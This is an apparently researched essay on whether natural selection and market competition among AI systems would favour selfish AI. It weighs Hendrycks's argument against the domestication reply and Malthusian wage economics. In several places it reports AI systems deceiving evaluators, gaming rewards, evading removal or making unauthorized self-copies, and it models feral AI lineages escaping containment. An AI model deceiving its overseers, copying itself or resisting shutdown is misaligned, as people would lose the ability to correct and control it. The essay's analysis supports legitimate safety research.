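# Natural selection among AI systems and whether cooperation with humans can last

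## What natural selection requires, and how AI systems could meet it

Natural selection among AI systems occurs when some kinds of system become common and others disappear because they multiply at different rates. Companies and users copy AI systems, modify them, pay to run them and eventually retire them. A model gets more hardware if it earns more than it costs, and loses hardware if nobody uses it. Over many rounds, traits that help a system spread should become more common, whether or not anybody wanted them. Biologists, economists and AI safety researchers have asked whether this process would favour AI systems that neglect humans or push them aside. They have also asked what could keep two populations cooperating when one is more powerful, reproduces faster and may cost less to keep.

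The English writer Samuel Butler raised this question in June 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, in which usefulness to people took the place of natural selection. He expected machines to become the superior race. He also thought they would probably treat people well, much as people treat horses and dogs, because machines would need humans to feed them, repair them and build their young. But he recognized that this argument could fail, because machines would depend entirely on people only until they had reproductive organs of their own, and people had an interest in giving them some. He ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed.

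More than a century later, Farmer and Belin (1991) gave the worry a modern form in *Artificial Life*. They predicted that within fifty to a hundred years humans would design organisms able to reproduce and to evolve beyond their original form. They expected these organisms to change very fast, because a designer can put a useful improvement directly into the next generation. At first, they thought, people would make the changes, editing another species' genome for the benefit of both, as engineers already revise the blueprints of cars. Later the tools might gain control of their own blueprints, and competition with humans could follow. Butler and his successors thus all put the turning point at the stage when machines no longer need people to reproduce.

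### Lewontin's conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to a short list that applies well beyond organisms. According to Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, a population evolves by natural selection while three things hold:

1. Variation: its members differ in form, function or behaviour.
2. Inheritance: offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations.
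3. Unequal reproduction: members with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory, though he also offers new formulations.

The list does not mention genes, and Lewontin said explicitly that cultural inheritance would also suffice. It does not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are already under selection if one divides faster than the other. Selection can even happen without cells. Lewontin described test-tube experiments in which bare RNA molecules evolved when supplied with a copying enzyme and raw materials. In the presence of a chemical that slowed copying, one mutant RNA doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original took 4.1 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute,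 so the mutant had no advantage. Whether an AI trait is "fit" likewise depends on the system's environment, which includes its customers, the price of chips and electricity, and the law.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the three conditions to AI to argue that selection will produce selfish systems. AI systems vary because developers and users want different things and adapt their systems accordingly. Inheritance can be nearly perfect when someone copies a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves), but it does not have to be. A model trained from scratch still inherits something if its makers reuse an architecture, dataset or training environment that worked before. Reproduction is unequal because people copy and imitate some systems more than others. Hendrycks points out that a system can gain from being useful or from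 merely appearing useful.

Lewontin worded the inheritance requirement differently in 1970 and 1985. The 1970 version requires that offspring resemble their parents in fitness, while the 1985 version, quoted in the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, requires that they resemble their parents in their traits. AI systems can inherit traits without inheriting fitness. Suppose that blunt answers win customers this year and lose them next year. The next model may inherit the bluntness perfectly and get no benefit from it, and selection then has no steady direction.

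These conditions are therefore easy to meet. Hendrycks observes that web browsers meet them, since Chrome's features spread to its rivals while Internet Explorer died out. In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels describe something stronger. They use the term "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, and they think such systems may soon emerge. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, welcome the idea but object that regulators have no measurable way to tell when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls.

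### Individuals, copies, generations and deaths

Biologists can usually count organisms, but with AI systems we first have to decide what to count. An *instance* is one running copy of an AI system. A *lineage* is a group of AI systems with a common descent, sharing weights, code or a training recipe that passes to their successors. A *variant* is a kind of AI system that differs from its competitors in some inherited trait. Ten thousand running copies of one chatbot are ten thousand instances of one lineage, and a retrained version that refuses fewer requests is a new variant within that lineage.

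Counting models can mislead because they differ enormously in size. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), the economists Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao instead count instances, defining an instance as a set amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A large model then counts as several instances, and population size measures computing power. An instance's offspring are the instances carried into the next cycle of training and deployment. Each cycle is one generation, which Lo and Zhao put at three months to a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation.

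Copying a model onto another server takes far less time than retraining it, but it produces more of the same variant. New variants arrive mostly with retraining, so for now it makes sense to measure a generation by the time between retrainings. Hendrycks imagines a future in which AI systems redesign themselves and a generation lasts minutes. The effects of selection build up over generations, so any forecast in years depends heavily on how long a generation lasts.

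Death is the hardest of the four notions to define, because an instance's weights stay on a disk after someone switches it off, and someone else can restart it years later. Butler raised the same problem about Victorian machinery in his letter, where he asked what machine ever dies in all its parts at once. For the purpose of counting, an instance dies when it stops running and nothing restarts or replaces it. A lineage dies out when none of its instances runs and no successor inherits from it. Instances that share weights and infrastructure may all fail at the same time, and this possibility is central to Lo and Zhao's model.

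The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* discusses David Hull's distinction between replicators, the things that get copied, and interactors, the things that interact with the environment and do well or badly in it. In AI, weights and training recipes are replicators, and running instances are interactors. Companies are a higher level, since they also grow and fail, and selection at one level may oppose selection at another. Lewontin gives the example of a mould in which an abnormal particle replicates at the expense of the normal one inside the cell, but a mould that carries only the abnormal kind dies. Similarly, an AI variant could crowd out its rivals inside a company and then ruin the company.

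### Who controls the copying

Müller and his colleagues distinguish scenarios by who controls reproduction. In a *breeder scenario*, humans decide which AI systems to copy and by what criteria, as a farmer does with cattle. This kind of selection, for traits humans want, is *domestication*. In an *ecosystem scenario*, AI systems multiply without human choice, and whatever spreads best becomes common. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), selection by itself does not make AI systems selfish or dangerous, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

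Natural selection and selective breeding are less distinct than their names suggest. A company that copies whichever model brings in the most revenue is strictly a breeder, because humans decide what to copy. But it may be that nobody at the company chose the other traits that come with high revenue. Human control over copying protects people only to the extent that the selection criteria match what is good for them.

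### Fitness as net growth

*Fitness*, here, is the rate at which a variant's numbers grow or shrink once copying, upkeep and removal have all entered the count. *Upkeep* means the resources needed to keep an instance (or a person) going for a given time. A simple formula captures the idea. Suppose that each instance earns an income every cycle, pays its upkeep, perhaps spends something on humans, and puts whatever is left into new copies. Then:

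growth factor per cycle = 1 + (income − upkeep − spending on humans) / cost of a new copy

The 1 stands for the instance itself, which carries on into the next cycle. If the amount in brackets is negative, the variant shrinks.

Take an instance whose income exceeds its upkeep by 10 units per cycle, and let a new copy cost 20. A variant that spends nothing on humans grows by a factor of 1 + 10/20 = 1.5. Its behaviour is *self-directed*: all its resources go into its own lineage's growth. A second variant spends 2 units per cycle on something that benefits people and grows by 1 + 8/20 = 1.4. Its behaviour is *helpful*, meaning that humans gain at some cost to the lineage's growth. (Lo and Zhao call such behaviour aligned.)

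If the self-directed variant starts as 1% of the population, there is one instance of it for every 99 helpful ones. Each cycle multiplies that ratio by 1.5/1.4, or about 1.07, so the two variants are equally common after ln 99 / ln(1.5/1.4) cycles, which is about 67. That takes about 17 years at three months a cycle, or 67 years at a year a cycle. After another 67 cycles, the self-directed variant makes up 99% of the population. This is slow compared with Lewontin's examples. In the evening primrose, one type of pollen had an advantage of 2.7 to 1 over another, enough to cut the frequency of the losing gene tenfold in 2.3 generations if nothing opposed it. At 1.07 to 1, a tenfold cut takes about 33 generations.

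The result depends on assumptions that could easily fail, starting with fixed growth rates. Over 67 cycles, a growth factor of 1.5 multiplies a population more than 600 billion times, which no supply of chips or electricity could support. Limits on growth do not necessarily prevent the takeover, though, and can make it faster. If competition cuts the surplus from 10 units to 2, the helpful variant spends its entire surplus on humans and stops growing, while its rival still grows by 10%.

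The table shows this case along with three ways in which humans might pay AI systems back.

| Change to the example | Growth factor, self-directed | Growth factor, helpful | Cycle in which the self-directed variant reaches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 1.40 | 67 |
| Surplus falls from 10 to 2 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 49 |
| Humans give 3 units to every instance | 1.65 | 1.55 | 74 |
| Humans give 2 units to helpful instances only | 1.50 | 1.50 | never |
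| Humans give 3 units to helpful instances only | 1.50 | 1.55 | never; it loses ground |

Faithful inheritance matters just as much. Suppose retraining turns some self-directed instances back into helpful ones each cycle. If it converts more than one in fifteen, the self-directed variant's own growth factor drops below 1.4 and it can no longer spread. Shutting down one in fifteen would also cancel its advantage. A small, steady correction is therefore enough to cancel a small advantage, provided whoever makes it can tell the two variants apart.

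### Winning against other AI systems, and displacing humans

The calculation shows which of two AI variants wins against the other. Writers on the subject often confuse this with the separate question of whether AI systems as a whole displace humans.

In the same example, the self-directed variant outcompetes the helpful one whether or not the population can grow, but people lose help only if it can't. A population of 100 instances, 99 of them helpful, spends 198 units per cycle on people. If the population can grow freely, the helpful variant keeps growing by 40% a cycle even as its share falls, so people receive more help every cycle. If hardware limits the population to 100 instances, help falls to 100 units per cycle by the time the self-directed variant makes up half the population, and then approaches zero. Even losing all of this help would leave people no worse off than before AI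 existed, unless they have come to rely on it or the AI systems also take land, energy or income that people need.

Lo and Zhao model humans and AI systems with separate growth equations and find that selection can favour some helpful behaviour, but too little for the human population to survive. AI could also displace people without any competition among AI systems. A single variant with no rivals would leave selection no variation to act on, but it could still outbid people for the resources they need to live.

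Butler hoped for and expected what would now be called a *mutualism* between the two populations, a lasting relation in which each does better with the other than without it. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) suggests that this relation might become hereditary if a parent's AI device passed its algorithms to the device given to the child. The human line and the AI line would then descend together.

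But mutual benefit does not determine which AI variant spreads. If helpful systems make people richer, and people then buy more computing power for every AI system, the self-directed variant gets its share without having helped. The third row of the table shows this case, in which the takeover still happens, but a little later. Lo and Zhao make the same objection to Butler, whose conjecture they then test formally. They argue that a lineage can depend completely on humans and still gain no advantage over its competitors by treating humans well. The outcome changes in the last two rows because of *reciprocity*, which means helping those who have helped and withholding help from those who have not. In the example, people have to return at least the 2 units that an instance gives up by helping, and they have to know which instances helped.

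## The argument that selection favours selfish AI, and the reply from domestication

Hendrycks expects that people will eventually have nothing to offer AI systems in return for their help, and so no way to reward the helpful ones. He observes that humans rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens have little to give back, and argues that AI systems far more capable than people would have as little reason to cooperate with humans. This is part of his larger argument that competition will fill the world with AI systems that spread at human expense, even if many developers want the opposite.

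### Hendrycks's argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Companies and armies compete, so they adopt whichever AI systems work best and supervise them less and less.
2. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, so natural selection acts on them.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and the conditions that lead to cooperation in nature will not hold between AI systems and humans.
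4. The most influential AI systems will therefore be selfish.

In later lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) adds that selection inevitably produces some misalignment, a gap between what AI systems do and what people want from them.

Hendrycks illustrates how competition reduces supervision by imagining a company whose AI system has written good advertisements for a year from detailed instructions. Its managers find they can simply ask for a new campaign. Later they may give the system a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies that resist these changes fall behind those that don't. Some users also weaken the rules, so that "don't break the law" becomes "don't get caught breaking the law". A system under the weaker rule can do everything a law-abiding one can, and can also break the law when doing so would be advantageous and go unnoticed.

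Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system's own information to spread, often at the expense of others. It requires no bad intentions. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs, so that their mother will mate again sooner, is selfish in this sense. An AI system that takes over a task and leaves somebody without a job is often selfish too. A bee that dies stinging an intruder also counts as selfish, because its relatives carry the same information. For the same reason, Hendrycks usually calls AI systems selfish if they help one another but not humans. The word covers doing harm as well as withholding help.

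He then argues that the usual sources of cooperation would fail to make AI systems cooperate with people. Kin selection favours helping a relative when relatedness exceeds the helper's loss divided by the relative's gain, and AI systems are far more closely related to one another than to people. Group selection favours groups whose members help each other, but AI systems would do better in groups of their own once humans contribute nothing. Moral reasoning would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems act on them.

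Most of the weight rests on the claim that selection will produce selfishness in the particular conditions of AI development. Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, a general description of how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average trait = (covariance of fitness and trait + average change between parent and offspring, weighted by fitness) / average fitness

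The two variants in the earlier example have growth factors of 1.5 and 1.4. If each makes up half the population, and self-directed instances score 1 and helpful ones 0, the covariance is 0.025 and average fitness is 1.45. With perfect inheritance, the self-directed share then rises from 50% to 51.7%. If people pay helpful instances enough, as in the last two rows of the earlier table, the covariance falls to zero or becomes negative.

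Hendrycks writes that once the basic conditions for natural selection hold, the only open question is how intense selection will be. But its direction is also open, because the covariance between a trait and reproductive success can be positive or negative. Whether harming people helps an AI system spread depends on who pays for the system, how much of its behaviour they can see, and what they do when they catch it causing harm.

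The economist Tyler Cowen objected that the argument lacked a model. The lack matters most at this step, because without a model nobody can tell whether a small gain from selfish behaviour outweighs a small risk that the owner notices and switches the system off, or whether the change would take five years or five hundred. Economists have since tried to build such a model.

Hendrycks anticipates the reply that developers will breed selfishness out. He answers that training often rewards the wrong thing, as with a boat-racing program that learned to circle through the same three targets for points and never finished the course. A system that understands its situation may also hide its selfish traits from selection. A developer who removes them may lose to a competitor who doesn't, and people who have come to depend on a system may find it too late to switch to another.

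### Darwinian spaces and domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but deny that much follows. They accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses a minimal definition, which also covers dog breeding, to show that selection acts on AI, but then predicts the result from what blind selection does in the wild.

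To separate these cases, they use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. A Darwinian space is an abstract space with one axis for each respect in which a population can be more or less Darwinian. Some populations score high on every axis and are paradigm cases of natural selection. Others are marginal. Empires grow at different rates but have no clear moment of reproduction, and most computer viruses multiply without mutating. These are the axes that matter most for AI:

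| Dimension | Paradigm case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional errors | Near-perfect; changes may come from errors or from designers |
| Size of changes | Small steps, each with a small effect on fitness | Often large leaps or new designs |
| Source of inherited traits | A small number of parents | Also competitors and older systems |
| Reason for success | The individual's own traits | Its traits, but also its owner's position in the market |
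| Guidance | None | People choose both the changes and the survivors |

Hendrycks's own example of web browsers illustrates the point about market position. Some people used Internet Explorer because Microsoft required it for certain websites and stopped them from removing it.

Boudry and Friederich think the most important factor is whether someone guides the selection. A breeder who looks ahead can favour traits that would be a handicap in the wild. Many breeds of dog are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. This process fully meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it produced the opposite of a selfish animal. But the outcome depends on what the breeder wants. Some breeders wanted fighting dogs, and an army that selects AI systems for lethality would also be domesticating them. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn against assuming that domesticated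 AI systems are safe.

Boudry and Friederich find it misleading to describe a cocker spaniel's genes as manipulating humans through floppy ears, because the breeder's taste already explains the ears. The spaniel also shows a weakness in Hendrycks's definition. A chatbot that spreads because people value its honest answers is promoting its own information too. In that thin sense, selection favours selfishness almost by definition, and the selfishness need not harm anyone.

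Competition might nevertheless produce systems that no breeder wanted. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became safer despite commercial and national rivalry. They credit regulation, liability and customers who cared about safety. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures at Pan Am, for example, legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and its makers do not understand its inner workings. But farmers bred crops for millennia without knowing genetics, although they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

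The comparison with aviation is limited, however, because a plane crash is public and kills customers. If an AI system quietly serves its buyer at the expense of strangers, the buyer has no reason to switch to another.

Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI system that works out what its breeders want and fakes it. They object that this scenario assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain, and that a Darwinian explanation would need deceptiveness to build up over many generations without developers selecting against it. The charge of circularity seems too strong to me, because selection can act on existing variation without any system having a motive to deceive. If some systems happen to behave better in tests than in use, developers who judge by the tests will copy them along with the honest ones.

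Their reassurance is also conditional. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems that copied themselves without human supervision could go feral, as domestic animals have done after escaping and breeding on their own. If such systems varied and competed over many generations, they might seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich doubt, however, that very intelligent systems would leave their own evolution to chance when they could plan it. But planning within each lineage does not stop selection between lineages. Companies, for example, plan carefully, and those whose plans lead to growth still displace the rest.

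### Evolvable AI

Müller and colleagues saw the danger as closer in *Evolvable AI*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in April 2026. Their breeder and ecosystem scenarios correspond closely to domestication and ferality. They worry that AI development could move from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem scenario, and that evolution would then be very fast.

One reason is that AI systems can inherit acquired traits. An AI agent that discovers a better procedure could write it into its successor's code, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit his muscles. In a press release on the paper, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that such systems could improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that a language model might also predict which functions it needs to replicate and survive,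 then find existing code for them and build it in. Bacteria do something similar when they take up resistance genes from other lineages.

Boudry and Friederich treat this borrowing as a reason to expect natural selection to have a weaker effect, because it mixes lines of descent. The example of bacteria suggests otherwise, since gene transfer mixes their lines of descent too, yet antibiotic resistance is one of the clearest known cases of selection. Borrowing helps a successful trait spread faster, even though it makes it harder to tell which lineage is succeeding.

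None of this requires human-level intelligence. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes Müller and his colleagues, who call "artificial general intelligence" an arbitrary threshold. They suggest the more critical point may come when evolvable systems are complex enough to evolve further complexity. Boudry agrees that the fixation on general intelligence is a mistake. Viruses and bacteria have virtually no intelligence, yet he notes that people have eradicated only smallpox after centuries of effort.

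Boudry disagrees about how near the danger is. His essay answers the PNAS paper point by point, and Quillette published a similar version in May 2026. Müller and his colleagues say some current methods are edging towards an ecosystem. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program in which a language model rewrites coding agents and tests the new versions. Boudry replies that people chose the tests, so people still decide which agents reproduce.

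The two sides also disagree about what domestication proves. Müller and his colleagues point out that breeders chose animals for traits such as fur or milk, which don't affect whether people can control them. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and people can control animals because their own cognitive ability is superior. Boudry answers that chess programs became far better than grandmasters without becoming any harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board. An AI system that writes code, operates other software and spends money can use the same abilities to do its job and to evade control.

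Another disagreement concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Müller and his colleagues think that selection by so many users, hobbyists and competitors looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry calls it breeding by many breeders, which is how most crops and dogs came about, and he expects different tastes to pull AI systems in different directions. That is plausible for traits on which buyers disagree. But a trait that helps a system win or keep every kind of buyer, such as low running costs or being hard to give up, would still spread through all the breeds.

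Müller and his colleagues add that platforms may select for engagement or for evading filters, even if the original developer selected for docility. Boudry compares this to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive. He says the harm comes from people pursuing profit, not from blind evolution. He therefore disputes what to call the process, but not that it does harm.

### The exchange of July 2026

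Boudry condensed his essay into a commentary for PNAS, published in July 2026 with a reply. He argued that the paper he was responding to had overstated how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders will be able to judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system does something disastrous once in a million uses, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. At a billion uses a day, the disaster would happen about a thousand times a day.

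They also say that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether the deception evolved or emerged from training. Systems could use that leverage to gain other abilities, such as replicating with inherited variation, which would make uncontrolled evolution possible. As evidence that the threat is near, they cite studies in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting, or exploited security holes to make unauthorized copies of themselves. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. They argue that regulators should act before the evidence is conclusive because so much is at stake.

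In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that excessive caution can also do harm, and gives the example of opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of deadlier fossil fuels. He concedes that AI breeders will probably see only behaviour, but says the same was true of dog breeders for thousands of years. However, an AI system, unlike a dog, might recognize that it is being tested.

Most of Boudry's reply concerns deception. In biology, a deceiver gains at the expense of the deceived. A moth with deceptive wing markings understands nothing, but its genes spread because the trick works. Boudry argues that a deployed language model's future propagation does not depend on whether it fools anybody. In his view, it only appears to deceive, just as a model that professes undying love only appears to be in love.

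He finds support in an essay by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler points out that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that have to survive. Many AI products are also loose assemblies of models that start up for one task and then stop, so they contain no lasting entity that could have an interest in surviving.

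Drexler's description fits what happens inside a training run, where an algorithm adjusts numbers to reduce errors and nothing has to stay alive. But genes do not struggle to survive on their own either. They spread or disappear depending on how the organisms that carry them fare. Similarly, parameters and training recipes last if the products built from them keep their customers and pass their tests. Drexler's assemblies do weaken this selection, because it is harder to tell which component made a product succeed.

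Boudry's own case for domestication depends on the same link. In his earlier essay, he reassured readers that AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it. If that is true, a model's propagation does depend on deception, because only deception that gets caught lowers its chances.

### Whether a market is a breeder

Darwin described a middle case between methodical selection, in which a breeder has a goal in mind, and natural selection. He called it unconscious selection: people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. A market for AI systems works mostly this way, because each buyer chooses a product but nobody chooses what AI systems in general will be like in ten years.

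*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. The experimenters gave 20 AI agents, all running the same language model, 25 rounds of arithmetic with five-digit numbers. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each task. Each agent earned 100 units for any answer it submitted. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of one of the five most profitable survivors' prompts.

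In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and average accuracy over ten runs rose from 37% to 94%. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token they wrote (a token is a word or part of a word). Output fell from 309 to 160 tokens per task, and accuracy from 37% to 10%.

Accuracy collapsed because the charge on tokens favoured prompts such as "You are a silent calculator", and the model usually gets these sums wrong when it doesn't write out its working. Nobody in the experiment wanted wrong answers, and the agents could not have been scheming, since they had no memory and nobody told them how payment worked. Rewording alone does not explain the collapse either. When Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though the change was not statistically significant.

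A defender of domestication could fairly object that the market for short answers had no customers who checked them. The paper describes its design as deliberately minimal, and in its other market, where mistakes cost money, selection strongly favours accuracy. Whether a market acts as a breeder therefore seems to depend on the trait. Buyers breed AI systems for traits they can see and are willing to pay for, but not for the other traits that come along with them. Boudry and Friederich's best examples, dog bites and plane crashes, are harms that people notice, whereas Hendrycks's argument is strongest for harms that buyers don't notice or that fall on somebody else.

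### How a loss of control would show

Control over reproduction comes in degrees. Boudry and Friederich note that house cats are at best partly domesticated, because the overwhelming majority choose their own mates. For AI, the clearest sign of lost control would be copies that no person decided to make and that keep running after people try to remove them. Such copies would show that a system had escaped, but evolution would also require them to differ in inherited ways that affect which of them last. The studies of self-copying in the PNAS reply show that AI systems can make copies, but are far from showing that a lineage persists and adapts. Rana and Singh suggest that regulators assess the whole agentic system around a model (the software that lets it act) as well as the model's own abilities.

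If such a lineage existed, early success against it could be misleading. Müller and his colleagues compare imperfect containment to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Suppose a million feral instances would grow by half each cycle if left alone, but defenders remove half of them each cycle. The population then shrinks by a quarter per cycle. But if one of the million is harder to find, so that defenders remove only a fifth of its descendants each cycle, this variant grows by 20% per cycle. The total population falls to about 400 by cycle 30, and the defenders seem to be winning. It then starts to rise, and passes a million again at about cycle 76.

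Boudry accepts the comparison with antibiotics but expects a stalemate, as with computer viruses, which defenders have contained for decades without a catastrophe. In this example, a stalemate requires defenders to notice the new variant and remove at least a third of it every cycle. Boudry expects docile AI systems to help the defenders. That would work only if people can tell docile systems from those that merely seem docile.

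Humans could also lose control while still formally making every decision. Hendrycks describes two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other so embedded in daily operations that switching it off would disrupt them. People will tend to keep the second, whatever its other traits. They control its reproduction, as breeders do, only if they would retire it for a trait they disliked, even when it was profitable. If a system's weights are open, its developer cannot retire it for everyone, because other people have copies that they can keep running and modifying.

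## Economics: what humans and AI systems cost to keep

Somebody has to pay for copies of AI systems, whoever controls the copying, so economists ask how much it costs to make and maintain another worker and how much a worker can earn. If AI systems can do all the work people do, multiply quickly and cost less to maintain, an old economic argument predicts that wages will fall below what a person needs to live. Whether people would die out or live comfortably on other income depends on what they own and what the law protects.

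### Malthus and copyable minds

The argument goes back to Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman who published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. When people earn more than their upkeep, more of their children survive and the population grows. But land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less food than the last. Income per person falls until it just covers upkeep, and the population stops growing.

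In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) explains that population growth kept most people very poor for thousands of years. After the Industrial Revolution, innovation began to outpace population growth, and wages rose. It helped that people multiply slowly, since raising and training a worker takes about twenty years, however high wages are.

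The economist Robin Hanson saw that copying would remove this protection. In *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), he imagined "uploads", software models of particular human brains that behave as the originals would. He assumed people would learn to scan brains before building human-level AI. A new copy of an upload can start work immediately, so the number of uploads can grow as fast as factories make hardware to run them.

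Hanson gives the example of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She agrees to be copied if the copy would earn enough to find life worth living. A lender pays for the copy's hardware, and the copy repays the loan from its wages. As long as lawyers earn more than that minimum, she keeps agreeing to be copied, and every copy adds to the competition. Wages for contract lawyers soon fall close to the lowest that any such upload will accept. There are then more contract lawyers, but a large fraction of them are copies of one person, and many of the original lawyers have lost their jobs.

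Selection then acts on what uploads value. Uploads who are reluctant to copy themselves become a smaller part of the population. Those who copy themselves for its own sake become numerous at first, but lose out later because many of their copies aren't profitable. Hanson expected selection to favour values that give a lineage the highest long-run return on its investments, and to eliminate spending on "frills" that don't make it more productive. Lenders would speed this up by lending to the uploads most likely to repay. By this logic, selection would also eliminate spending on help for outsiders unless that help was profitable.

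Hanson was nevertheless optimistic about everyone else. He expected total wealth to rise while wages fell, so people who owned land or shares, or had lent money to uploads, could stop working and still get richer. Their descendants would be rich but make up a shrinking part of the population. Hanson later developed the scenario in his book *The Age of Em* (2016).

Unlike AI systems, uploads are people, who can own property and turn down work. An AI instance that belongs to a company gets no wages and has no say over whether it is copied. The price of its work can fall to the cost of hardware and electricity without anyone having to accept a hard life.

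### Two populations that need resources

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, extended the argument from uploads to AI systems. Economists normally treat humans as agents and machines as objects. *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) treats both as agents that use up scarce resources and supply work. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, from the Darden School of Business, he explains that people need food and machines need electricity. He calls this an evolutionary view, with the two populations living in symbiosis and evolving together. But he also describes a "Malthusian race" between them, and expects that without corrective action life will become unlivable for the vast majority of people.

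*Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Korinek, 2018) argues that a "machine-only" economy is feasible, contrary to the common objection that companies will always need human customers. Power companies could sell electricity to chip factories, which could sell chips to power companies, and both could grow without selling anything to people. Such an economy may be pointless from a human point of view, but it would not collapse for lack of demand.

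*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, describes two ways AI could make the economy richer and workers poorer. Innovators may keep most of the gains, and AI may lower wages while raising the income from things that remain scarce, such as land. The second also makes it easier to compensate workers. Landowners would have done nothing to earn the extra income, so a government could tax it without discouraging production and give the money to workers. Under plausible conditions everybody could end up better off, even if machines did most of the work, but the market would not bring this about by itself.

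### Gains from trade without a living wage

Many economists would reply that people can always find work because of comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less of other things by doing it than someone else would. Even if one party is better at everything, both gain when each specializes in the tasks where it has a comparative advantage and they trade. This is why rich countries benefit from trading with poor ones.

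The principle is correct, but it doesn't determine how large the gains will be. Suppose an AI system does an hour of a person's work for $2, and the person needs $3 an hour to live. No employer has a reason to pay $3 for what costs $2, so the wage cannot stay above $2. The person can still find work, but can't live on the wage. In AEI's *5 quick questions for economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Korinek says that the theory predicts mutually advantageous exchange, but not that the terms will be good enough to live on.

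A fuller example shows both the gain and its limit. Suppose that in an hour an AI instance (with a robot, where it needs one) can write 20 reports or make 4 meals, while a person can write 1 report or make 2 meals. The AI is better at both. But it gives up 5 reports for each meal, and the person gives up only half a report, so the person should make meals. What this pays depends on how much it costs to hire the AI:

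| | AI instances plentiful | AI instances scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an instance for an hour | $2 | $20 |
| Price of a report written by AI | $0.10 | $1 |
| Price of a meal made by AI | $0.50 | $5 |
| Person's hourly earnings from reports | $0.10 | $1 |
| Most a person can earn per hour from meals | $1 | $10 |

In both columns, the person can earn up to ten times more by specializing in meals. Those earnings provide a good living if AI instances are scarce, but only a third of what the person needs if AI instances are plentiful.

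If an AI instance brings in $20 an hour and costs much less than that to run, its owner has a reason to make more copies. The added copies tend to lower the price of the work until an hour of it brings in only enough to cover hardware and electricity. Malthus made the same argument about human populations, but AI systems can double in number in far less than twenty years.

### How far wages could fall

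Recent models differ on whether this process would take wages below human upkeep. In these models, *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do all the work people do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AGI arrives and that computing power then grows without limit. He divides work into bottlenecks, which the economy needs to keep growing, and supplementary work, which it doesn't. Energy and food production are probably bottlenecks. The arts and hospitality may be supplementary, and people may keep that work for themselves.

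AI eventually takes part in all the bottleneck work. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output then becomes a sum:

output = value of one unit of computing × (all computing power + computing power needed to replace all workers)

A worker therefore earns the value of the computing power needed to replace them. If replacing an hour of your work would take 10 units of computing power, and each unit could produce $0.50 of goods elsewhere, your hourly wage is $5 and stays there however large the economy grows. Supplementary work pays less than the cost of automating it, because otherwise AI would take it over. Wages never reach zero, but labour's share of total income falls to zero in the long run.

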